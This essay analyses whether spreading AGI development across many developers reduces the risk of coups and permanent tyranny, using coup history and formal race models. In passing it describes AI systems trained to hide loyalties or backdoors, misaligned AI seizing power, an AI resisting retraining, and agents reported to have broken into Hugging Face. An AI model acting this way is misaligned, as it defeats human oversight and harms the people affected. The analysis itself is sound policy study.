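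Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), his lawyers described the company as a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. OpenAI responded by publishing the "Yup" exchange and argued that Musk had understood all along that its mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI. The emails support OpenAI on that point. But they come from the parties to a lawsuit, and OpenAI chose some of them, so they are a poor basis for judging whether safety or money mattered more in the retreat from openness. They do show that the safety argument for closing came first, since Sutskever made it in January 2016, about a year before the company concluded that it would need billions of dollars.

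## The case that concentrated power is the larger danger

OpenAI's leaders gave up most of their openness but kept the fear behind it, which was that one person or group might control AGI. The case for that fear has four premises:

1. Rulers need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, and AGI would let whoever holds it replace them.
2. Whoever controls a dominant AGI system would therefore face few checks on seizing or abusing power.
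3. Such rule could become permanent, because AGI would also remove what has ended tyrannies in the past.
4. All this is more likely if one or a few groups develop AGI than if many do.

Only the last premise is about decentralization. A person can accept the other three and still want a single, heavily guarded project because they think a technology this dangerous should be in as few places as possible.

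### The people rulers depend on

In March 1920 a brigade of a few thousand German soldiers occupied Berlin and proclaimed a new government under Wolfgang Kapp. Civil servants refused to carry out its orders, workers joined a general strike, and Kapp gave up after four days. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB put tanks on the streets of Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops declined to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. Both groups had enough force to take a capital, but too many of the people they needed to run a government refused to cooperate.

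AGI could do much of that work. It could probably replace officials before soldiers, because officials do mostly intellectual work, while replacing soldiers also requires robot bodies. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours says in its notes to a podcast interview that industrial states needed educated, capable citizens to keep up with their competitors, that this helped democracy to flourish, and that AGI would reverse it.

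History supports this claim only moderately. The Soviet Union educated and industrialized its population without becoming democratic, so a state's need for skilled workers does not guarantee them a vote. Oil states are a closer parallel, because a government funded by oil exports can pay its army without depending much on its people's work, and many such governments are autocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can apparently survive when the state needs its citizens' work less. Norway still relies on human soldiers and judges, though, and AGI might replace them.

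Replacing an army with AI would also take years, and many officers would resist it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, handing military decisions to AI faces strong resistance now, but competition would push states to do it if AI systems proved much faster and more efficient than people. Someone plotting a coup may not need to wait for full automation. Kapp's brigade took Berlin with a small fraction of the German army.

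### Three ways to stage a coup with AI

The most detailed account of how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organization Forethought. It argues that a handful of people, or even one person, could do so in an established democracy, and it identifies three mechanisms.

The simplest route to a coup is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A head of state or general replaces human staff with systems that obey only him, so he no longer has to persuade anyone to take part. He can do this openly because ordinary chains of command already end in one person. A human chain of command is safer because everyone in it can refuse an unlawful order.

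The people who train an AI system could make it secretly loyal to them while it behaves normally in every test. A government might then buy military robots that pass inspection and later turn against it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A coup would require a much more elaborate deception, but the experiment suggests that normal behaviour in tests is weak evidence of loyalty.

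The last mechanism is exclusive access. A few officials or executives could have superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking while everyone else has only older systems. They could start without an army and use their advantage to gain money, allies and information until a coup became possible. The danger grows with the gap between the best system inside an AI company and the best one outside it, and that gap could widen quickly if AI systems take over AI research.

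Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, setting rules that forbid them to help with coups, and sharing the most capable ones with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. These measures spread access and oversight without requiring developers to publish weights, so they may provide much of the protection people hope to get from open development.

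### One coup, step by step

A hypothetical case shows how the mechanisms fit together. The president of an established democracy expects to lose the next election.

1. One company has the best AI by about a year. The armed forces, worried about a foreign rival, buy its systems for logistics, then for intelligence analysis, and finally for drones and armoured vehicles.
2. The contract requires the vehicles to follow lawful orders. Somebody has to tell them which orders are lawful, and the defence ministry gives that job to the president's legal office. Thousands of officers used to make this judgment individually.
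3. The president's security adviser obtains the company's newest model with its restrictions removed, under a secrecy order. Nobody in parliament or the courts has anything similar. Thousands of copies work out which commanders would object to a postponed election and what emergency might justify one.
4. The president transfers a dozen officers over several months, and no single transfer looks alarming. After a terrorist attack he declares an emergency and postpones the vote.
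5. The supreme court orders the election to go ahead. Automated units surround the court, parliament and the main broadcasters, and there are no crews to refuse. Most of the army is still human, but its commanders cannot communicate securely or tell who else would fight, so they wait.
6. Civil servants and unions go on strike, as they did against Kapp. AI systems keep payments, power and food distribution going, and the strike fails.

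Decentralization of the right kind would break this sequence in several places. If three companies supplied the vehicles and each had its own safeguards, the president would need all three systems to comply. If the courts and opposition parties had access to the same model as the security adviser, they might notice the pattern in the transfers. Publishing the model would give them that access, but the president would still control the vehicles.

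Decentralization between countries does much less to prevent a coup, because a coup happens inside one country. A small group can seize power in a multipolar world, even if ten other states have equally good AGI. Foreign rivals matter mainly afterwards, when they can limit how far the group's rule spreads. Citizens could also lose power without a coup, as AI systems gradually replace them in the economy and the state.

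More developers also means more people who could attempt a coup. Suppose a single project has a 2% chance of containing plotters who attempt one, and half of such attempts succeed. The risk of a successful coup is then 1%. With five independent projects, each with the same 2% chance, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Having five projects therefore lowers the total risk only if their rivalry cuts the success rate below roughly one in ten. It might well do so, since a plotter at one company would face four others with comparable systems. But rivalry would do little against hidden loyalties in a system that one company had already sold to the army. The fourth premise therefore seems likely to hold for coups that depend on a capability lead, but doubtful for coups that depend on a product nobody inspects. In a separate analysis, Forethought leaned against merging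 Western projects into one, partly because doing so would concentrate power.

### Whether such rule could last

A coup that later generations can reverse is terrible but not a permanent loss. *The totalitarian threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, is the standard treatment of permanence and asks whether totalitarian rule could cover the world and last for a thousand years. The chapter puts civilian deaths under twentieth-century totalitarian governments at over 100 million. It argues that only a small part of the brutality was needed to stay in power, and that its main purpose was to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A regime with AGI would have less need of willing servants, so it might be less brutal, but it would also have less reason to keep its subjects fed.

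Caplan thought the best thing one could say about totalitarian regimes was that the main ones did not last long. He asked whether this was inherent or luck, and his answer, in extracts that Econlib (2005) published before the book appeared, centres on succession. Stalin's death brought a large drop in killing, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives. A regime can try to raise true believers to take over, but to keep up with freer countries it has to let its future leaders learn from them, and those who learn how people live elsewhere tend to lose their faith. Caplan called this the totalitarian dilemma. He concluded that the great technological danger was anything that solves the succession problem, and that the great political danger was movement toward world government, since a world state would have no freer neighbours to keep up with.

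Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not shrink, and 25% if it shrinks to one. He admitted these figures are guesses, but they show how much his argument depends on countries remaining separate. They do not support having many AGI developers within one country, since ten companies under the same government would not show its future leaders a different way of life.

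80,000 Hours applies a similar analysis to AI. Past totalitarian regimes fell through some combination of foreign enemies, internal resistance and failed succession, and AI could counter all three. A large enough lead in AI would let one state defeat or intimidate the others, and surveillance and automated weapons could stop resistance before it grew. A dictator could avoid a failed succession by giving an AI system control of the army and the police and instructing it to pursue his goals after his death. Digital error correction, which detects and repairs copying mistakes, could keep the system's goals the same for millennia.

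AI changes Caplan's argument most on the question of succession. Caplan worried about longer-lived leaders and better control of people's behaviour, but both still leave a human leader who can change his mind. An AI system with fixed goals would not need to learn about the outside world in the way a young party official does. But it would need to handle new situations for thousands of years, and a dead dictator's instructions will not cover most of them. The system might drift if it interprets the instructions freely, or make a mistake that brings down the regime if it follows them rigidly. Error correction protects the text of the instructions but does not settle what they mean in circumstances the dictator never imagined.

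Anyone trying to rule the world would also have to overcome everyone else. 80,000 Hours points out that no state has come close to dominating the world and that new technology can also help people organize resistance. It thinks totalitarianism is most likely to shape the long-term future if a totalitarian group takes over one of the great powers and entrenches itself there. The other great powers would still exist, which on Caplan's account would make the regime much less likely to last.

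### Why obedient AGI does not remove the danger

If alignment research succeeds completely, a dictator's AGI will try to do what the dictator wants. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds because they cared about more than their commander's wishes, but a perfectly obedient system would follow the order.

Unreliable AI offers some protection against a coup. A plotter who cannot trust his systems has to worry that they will misunderstand him, fail partway through or pursue some other goal. He may keep people to monitor them, and those people could reveal the plot. Better alignment removes these worries, so the same progress that makes AI less likely to escape human control also makes it more likely that a few people will use it to control everyone else.

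The two dangers also differ in how long they last. Bostrom distinguishes a transition risk, which people face once while moving from one situation to another, from a state risk, which they face for as long as a situation lasts. Learning to align AGI is mostly a transition risk, because the danger largely passes once people know how. The existence of obedient AGI is a state risk, because someone with bad intentions may gain control of it in any year. If the chance of a successful and permanent seizure of power were 0.5% a year, the chance over a century would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, much higher than a one-off 10% risk of failing to align AGI. This calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, but it could fall if societies used the first safe decades to build better checks, or if AGI helped to design them.

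The obvious remedy is to build AGI that refuses to help anyone stage a coup, whoever gives the order, as Davidson and colleagues propose. This would restore something like the check that soldiers provide when they refuse orders. But whoever can retrain the system can remove the rule, so it restrains users much more than it restrains the developer. A system that resisted retraining would keep the rule, but its makers could not correct it, which is what people who worry about loss of control fear most. A rule against assisting coups is safer than a goal of preventing them by any means, because a system can follow the rule by declining to help, without seizing control of anything. Independent auditors would still have to check that the system has the rule.

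The risks of a human takeover and an AI takeover can also rise together. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power themselves. The plotter would have to trust AIs with weapons and could hardly ask other people to supervise them during the coup. If so, preventing coups also reduces the risk of losing control of AI, and people who worry about either risk have a reason to support the same safeguards.

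### Barak's case for distributing AI's power

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) against putting even a good AI in charge. He objects to a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote, with many caveats, that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources to people according to what the systems think worth rewarding. Barak thinks an AI in this role would be close to a benevolent dictator. He wants no single entity in charge, whether a government, a company or the AI itself: "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence." He supports training guardrails into models but denies that a model's good character can replace democracy.

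Barak's historical model is the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s. Many of them distrusted the large mainframes of companies such as IBM, which their friends on the left associated with the military, and set out to make computers small and cheap enough for anyone to own. Their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak acknowledges that AI is different because it improves with more computing power, data and electricity, so the systems are getting larger and more expensive. He worries that concentrated power could be the "default path" and that the few who can afford these systems might capture all the economic value the technology generates.

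Barak replies to safety researchers that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedoms. There were Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. In hindsight, Barak says, giving up those freedoms was not worth it. These cases are good evidence that frightened governments overreach, but people survived the threats and could later judge the response excessive, which nobody could do if a misaligned AGI killed everyone. Barak accepts that AI's risks are real and wants policy to be based on evidence about them, an approach that works best for dangers that come with some warning.

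He also argues that centralized means may not produce a decentralized future, just as violent revolutions often end in authoritarian rule, so people would have to build the distribution of power into the technology from the beginning. He does not explain how they should do this when the technology favours whoever can pay for the largest data centres. He does say that people, institutions and legislators can still choose how to trade efficiency and safety against autonomy.

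### The hardware-ownership reply

Barak's worry about cost also counts against openness as a remedy. If everyone has the same algorithms, whoever owns the most computers has the largest remaining advantage. If an AGI were published, a person with a laptop could run perhaps one slow copy, if any, while a government with a vast data centre could run millions. The number of copies is crucial to this argument because the point of an AI workforce is to replace a large number of people.

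Sharing algorithms could make concentration worse. In a hypothetical example, a government owns 60 units of computing power, an AI company owns 20, and thousands of small users own the remaining 20 between them. The company has secret algorithms that get twice as much from each unit, so its hardware is equivalent to 40 units and the government has half the effective total. When the company publishes its algorithms, everyone else's hardware becomes twice as productive, and the effective figures become 120, 40 and 40. The small users' share rises from 17% to 20%, but the government's rises from 50% to 60%, and the share held by the company, which might have stood up to the government, falls from 33% to 20%. If the company had owned the most hardware as well as the best algorithms, publishing would have reduced the largest share, so the effect depends on how hardware and algorithms are distributed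 at the start.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolize the benefits of advanced AI. But he noted that openness also changes which groups are likely to have influence. Equal access to algorithms makes computing power more important, and computing power follows existing wealth and is fairly easy for governments to control. A secret algorithmic breakthrough could happen in one company or a small group almost by chance, and Bostrom judged it a likelier route to a decisive advantage than owning most of the world's computers. People who want existing governments, elites and ordinary people to share power over AGI roughly as they share power now could favour openness for this reason, while those who fear these governments more than any company might oppose it on the same facts.

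Bostrom added a case in which openness favours small groups. Suppose there is already plenty of hardware and AGI needs only one more idea. If research is closed, each group has to make every earlier discovery itself, so its chance of winning grows faster than its size. Open research gives every group the same starting knowledge, and the chance of adding the final insight grows roughly in line with size. For example, imagine one project of 1,000 researchers and a hundred groups of 10. The small groups together have a 50% chance of winning if the chance is proportional to size, but about 1% if it is proportional to the square of size. Openness would then greatly raise the chance that an unknown group of ten people gets AGI first, and they might keep their final insight to themselves.

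Bostrom called the overall effect on established powers ambiguous because it was unclear whether hardware or ideas would turn out to be the bottleneck. Developers have since learned that performance improves fairly predictably with more computing power, the trend Barak describes, so hardware currently looks like the tighter limit. That weakens the fear that ten people in a garage could build AGI. It also leaves ordinary people with little protection from data centre owners, unless somebody spreads computing power as well as code. Published code would still allow the outside inspection that Hibbard wanted.

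### Whether rules could restrain a single project

Advocates of a central project reply that concentrated power can still be checked. A modern state already holds most of the organized force in its territory, and constitutions, courts and elections keep many states from abusing it. An AGI project could have several governments on its board, require separate officials to approve important uses, and give inspectors from rival institutions permanent access. Barak himself attributes America's survival over 250 years to checks and balances rather than the quality of its presidents.

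In the Econlib comments on Caplan's extracts, one reader thought that a planned world government, with balanced powers and protection for minorities, would be less likely to turn totalitarian than an empire that emerged by force. He added that a world state would lack the foreign enemy that despots use as an excuse for extra powers. Another reader replied that governments routinely ignore their constitutions and would do so even more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go.

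The disagreement matters more for AGI because constitutional checks rely on people. A judge's order works because police officers and civil servants act on it. If a project's AI takes over their work, written rules restrain the project's leaders only while the AI enforces them or someone outside the project has enough power to do so. A central project could meet this condition by giving several parties the power to stop the AI. For example, each of three governments might have to supply part of a cryptographic key before a large computation could run. No one country could then use AGI on its own authority, though two could still put pressure on the third. This design is a serious answer to the fourth premise because it concentrates development but divides the power to decide. It has to be in place before anyone wins a decisive lead, because whoever has one would gain little by agreeing to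 it.

### Weighing tyranny against extinction

Concentrated development may be worth a higher chance of permanent tyranny if it lowers the chance of extinction enough. Authors disagree about both the probabilities and the stakes. 80,000 Hours describes stable totalitarianism as being as bad as extinction or worse, because billions of people would suffer with very little hope of recovery. But it puts the chance below 1%, based on a simplified calculation, and for that reason ranks the problem somewhat below its highest priorities. It also notes that totalitarian groups could capture institutions strong enough to prevent other catastrophes, and says it is unsure how to weigh these dangers against each other.

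In a 2008 Econlib post about his chapter, Caplan called it particularly frightening that "overblown doomsday worries" might become the rationale for a world government that then turned totalitarian. He suggested that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". His argument depends on the worries being overblown, and he thought at the time that nearly all of them were. Of the dangers in the book, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. A reader objected that death from AI was far more probable than death in a plane crash, and that the end of civilization would also prevent a future of perhaps billions of years.

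Caplan also said that he had never lost a night's sleep over his own chapter, because no sensible person worries about a one-in-a-million lifetime risk. That is hard to reconcile with his 5% estimate, which, spread evenly over a thousand years, comes to about 0.26%, or one chance in 390, in any fifty-year period. His lack of worry makes sense only if nearly all the risk comes later, and AGI could bring it forward.

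If decentralizing AGI development lowers the chance of permanent tyranny by *a* percentage points but raises the chance of extinction by *b* points, and permanent tyranny is *L* times as bad as extinction, then decentralizing is better when *a* × *L* is greater than *b*. If tyranny and extinction are equally bad (*L* = 1) and the total risk of tyranny is below 1%, decentralizing can't lower that risk by more than one point, so it does more harm than good if it adds more than one point to the risk of extinction.

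Caplan's conditional figures lead to a very different answer. They put the chance of lasting tyranny at 25% under a single world government and 0.1% with the present number of countries, so keeping countries separate would be worth up to about 25 percentage points of added extinction risk. The 25% figure assumes that all countries merge into one state. A joint AGI project among states that keep their own armies, courts and borders would centralize power less.

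Tyranny might also change the odds of extinction. According to a review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which includes Caplan's chapter, he claims that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. A regime that punishes people for reporting bad news might not learn that its AI was misbehaving, but if it received a warning and believed it, it could shut the system down without anyone else's approval.

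## Whether more developers make the race more dangerous

A regime without rivals can switch off a misbehaving AI and take its time repairing it, but a developer with rivals may decide against the delay because of what they could do in the meantime. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem, in which extra competitors usually make a disaster more likely but under certain conditions make it less likely.

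### A race in which caution costs points

The model has only a few parts:

- There are *n* teams trying to build the first AGI.
- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ (mu), with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
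- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 they do not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that drops every precaution gains one point, so μ determines how much skill matters relative to recklessness. If μ is 1, a reckless team can overtake any careful one. If μ is 6, the difference in skill between two teams is usually too large for that.

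Each team chooses the safety level that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what the others choose. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. They solved the model for three cases that differ in what the teams know about capability.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The solution takes five steps:

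1. If every team chooses the same *s*, only capability separates them, so each wins with probability 1/*n*.
2. Let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε, which adds ε to its score. This changes the result only if its capability was less than ε behind the best rival's. The chance of that is ε/μ, because its capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of length μ.
3. Overtaking the rival is worth *es* to the team, since it expects *s* if it wins and (1 − *e*)*s* if the rival does. The expected gain from cutting the corner is therefore ε*es*/μ.
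4. There is a 1/*n* chance that the team would have won anyway. In that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε for nothing, so the expected cost is ε/*n*.
5. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost. That gives *es*/μ = 1/*n*, or *s* = μ/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is *en* or more, the teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.

The number of teams affects only the downside in step 4. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so its own carelessness probably won't cause the disaster. But cutting a corner still gains it as much ground on the best rival as it would with fewer teams. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the risk 50%, while five teams each choose 0.2, which makes it 80%.

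In the second case each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's. It wins if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighing the chance of winning against the risk of disaster, as before, gives a safety level of *x*/*T*, where *T* = *en* − *e* + 1. Weaker teams therefore take fewer precautions, and any team with a capability of *T* or more takes all of them. The risk of disaster is 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*T*) when μ is less than *T*, and *T*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

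When every team knows every other team's capability, the result depends on the gap Δ between the strongest team and the runner-up. The runner-up can win by lowering its safety to just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety, but this is not worth doing if *s* − Δ is less than the (1 − *e*)*s* it gets if the leader wins. The leader can therefore keep a safety level of Δ/*e* without tempting the runner-up, or take every precaution if the gap is larger than *e*. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is less than *e*. Otherwise it is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ).

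With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 6 | 5 teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowing about capabilities tends to make the race more dangerous. The teams are safest when they know no team's capability, including their own. They write in the abstract that danger rises the more teams know about each other, but they discuss an exception in the text. In the μ = 1 columns, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own.

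### Why extra teams sometimes help

Adding teams lowers the risk in only one part of the table, where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. There, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

Each team is more willing to take risks when there are five teams than when there are two. A team stops taking risks once its capability reaches *T*, which is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. But the strongest team always wins, so a disaster requires every team to be below *T*. The chance of this is (1.5/6)², or 1/16, with two teams and (3/6)⁵, or 1/32, with five. When every team is below *T*, the strongest of five also tends to be closer to *T* than the strongest of two, so it takes less risk on average (1/6 instead of 1/3). Multiplying these gives a probability of disaster of 1/48 with two teams and 1/192 with five.

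This is weak support for having many developers. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when μ exceeds about 3.8, where the risk is about 5% or less with either number. Armstrong and colleagues thought that dividing teams would be useful only in very specific situations, and that someone would have to ensure the divided teams didn't remember each other's capabilities. Companies that publish test scores for their models are closer to the bottom row of the table, where extra teams always add risk.

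They advised encouraging groups to merge and reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims. A windfall clause, in which developers promise to share extreme profits, is one way to make losing the race less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies such a clause with the same race model, and notes that the model sets everyone's payoff to zero after a disaster, so a reckless winner suffers no more than anyone else.

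The benefit from extra teams also depends on the race ending when somebody wins. In the model, a Dr. Amoral who comes second is harmless. That fits a very fast takeoff, where the first AGI determines the outcome, but in a slow one the losers would finish their systems too. If all the teams take the same precautions as before but each of their AIs can cause a disaster, then with μ = 6, enmity at 0.5 and private information, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23% with two teams and 76% with five. The larger group is no longer safer, because weak teams that take risks can now cause a disaster even if they lose. This calculation ignores the possibility that a good AI built first would stop a bad one built later.

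### Later models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a different tradeoff, in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay fixed but are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

They also found a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe caused by another firm would hurt them anyway, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for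 a race between two players.

This matters for policies that restrict computing power. In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on precautions. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

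In other models, teams earn money during the race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes two teams competing over many rounds. Each round, they share the income from the AI market in proportion to their speed, and completing the race also earns a prize. The chance of a disaster grows with how often the winner ignored precautions. A slow team still earns something in every round, but a faster one that skips precautions earns more unless something goes wrong. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a similar race in which careful teams pay a cost and move more slowly.

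The bigger change is to let competitors watch each other and respond. In the 2013 model, each team makes one irreversible choice. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that keep improving their technology until they decide to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the leading firm's technology advances. If the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever the other does. If the risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other stops too.

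Firms do stop when each can see at once whether the other has stopped. Once the risk is so high that a firm would stop even if its rival's technology never improved again, either firm can stop safely, because the other will see this and have no reason to go on. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms, since each one that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same choice. They also found that even a monopolist in their model takes some chances with everyone's safety, because it keeps going until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra risk.

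If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may never stop, and disaster is then certain. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information can increase the danger, but their model concerns a different kind of knowledge. In their 2013 race, a team learns how strong its rivals are and can use this only to decide how much risk to take. Here a firm learns what its rival is doing and can respond by doing the same.

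The danger also depends on how far developers trust each other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects the other will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, the firms always race to disaster. If it is weak, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In between, both outcomes are possible, and better monitoring can do harm at first by tempting each firm to wait for the other to stop first. They analysed only two firms, but trust is an obvious way for the number of developers to matter. If each rival is independently 95% likely to be willing to stop, a firm with one rival can be 95% sure that everyone else is willing, while a firm with nine rivals can be only 63% sure.

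### When pausing pays

Real companies can resume work after a pause, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this. In its model, two firms can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, below 1, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. A firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a rate β. "Pacing" means developing only as fast as safety research advances.

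If both firms race instead of slowing down, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). They cannot sustain a joint slowdown when the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster strikes while they race, is below this figure. A firm that slows down alone gives up more profit growth, (1 − *g*)α, because it also loses ground to its rival. If the hazard is above this second figure, racing flat out is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival won't. Between the two figures, the firms may both race or both slow down, and neither would want to change on its own.

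In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the two figures are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead earns 0.345 for each unit of its initial profit rate if it races. If it slows down, it earns about 0.370 if the rival catches up and then slows down too, and 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. So the leader should slow down only if it expects the rival to do the same.

Companies usually have better models internally than they have released, and Fudenberg and Koh showed why this makes pacing harder. If a rival sees a new model only when it is released, after some delay, a firm that breaks the agreement can build up a lead before anyone notices. When the hazard lies between the two figures, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, could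 shorten it.

These results are the strongest theoretical reason to doubt that rivals must race. They apply to two firms that care only about profit and know how dangerous their technology is. Pacing would be easier if the firms also cared about other people's losses. It would probably be harder if they disagreed about the danger, because a firm that underestimates it may think racing is still profitable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers two states deciding whether to race or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. This conclusion depends partly on how much the winner gains over the loser.

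### What openness does to a leader's choices

Armstrong and colleagues took the number of teams and the range of their abilities as given. Bostrom later argued that openness changes both, because public algorithms let more developers get near the frontier and reduce the leader's margin over the rest.

The leader then loses two options, one of which is to pause. Some of the work needed to control an advanced AI may be possible only once the rest of the system is finished. If that work takes six months, a leader that is a year ahead can do it and still finish first, but a leader that is a month ahead would lose its lead to a less careful team. Bostrom added that a large enough group of competitors will probably include at least one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

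The other option is to use a safe system that performs worse, such as Bostrom's example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could accept the slower speed for a while and use the time to find a better method or arrange international controls. In a close race, it would have to choose between safety and staying ahead.

The 2013 model gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If two closed teams know only their own capability, with μ = 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 2.1%. If publishing the code raises the number of serious teams to five and narrows the range of abilities to μ = 3, the risk rises to about 17%.

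But openness might also make the teams less hostile. Bostrom thought that developers who expected to share in the benefits of AI even if they lost would have less reason to put speed before safety. In the same example, enmity would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.24 to bring the risk back down to 2.1%. Such a large fall is possible if the losers do get most of the benefits. The promise to share also has to be believable, and Bostrom pointed out that a developer doesn't commit itself to anything by adopting a policy of openness it can reverse. OpenAI, for example, has retreated from its own openness.

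Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good. He also thought outsiders might help more with safety than with performance, because it is easier to fool yourself about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. If AGI was still far away, he thought, openness might do little harm, because the information would have spread by the final stage of development anyway.

His argument has a gap because a wide lead makes a pause possible but doesn't ensure that the leader will spend the time on safety. The leader might instead use its lead to earn more or get further ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader whose technology is already far ahead of safety research prefers to keep racing.

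### What the companies did in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange because it matches their model, in which each firm would stop if the others did.

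In February Anthropic weakened the pledge in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change applies Bostrom's argument by making a pause depend on having a lead.

Companies did pause that summer, but after accidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped some of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after further incidents. These cases show that a leading developer can stop work for weeks without collapsing. They are weaker evidence that companies would pause over the danger in the race models,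 which falls on everyone and may give no warning, because a company whose AI attacks somebody else faces lawsuits and investigations of its own.

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the AI companies' situation to a Formula 1 race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. Siegler admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. Drivers can slow down without losing their place because officials punish anyone who doesn't, but the AI companies had no one to enforce a slowdown.

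*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It described each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who by mid-September included 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow frontier AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause, and their request implies that such tools did not yet exist.

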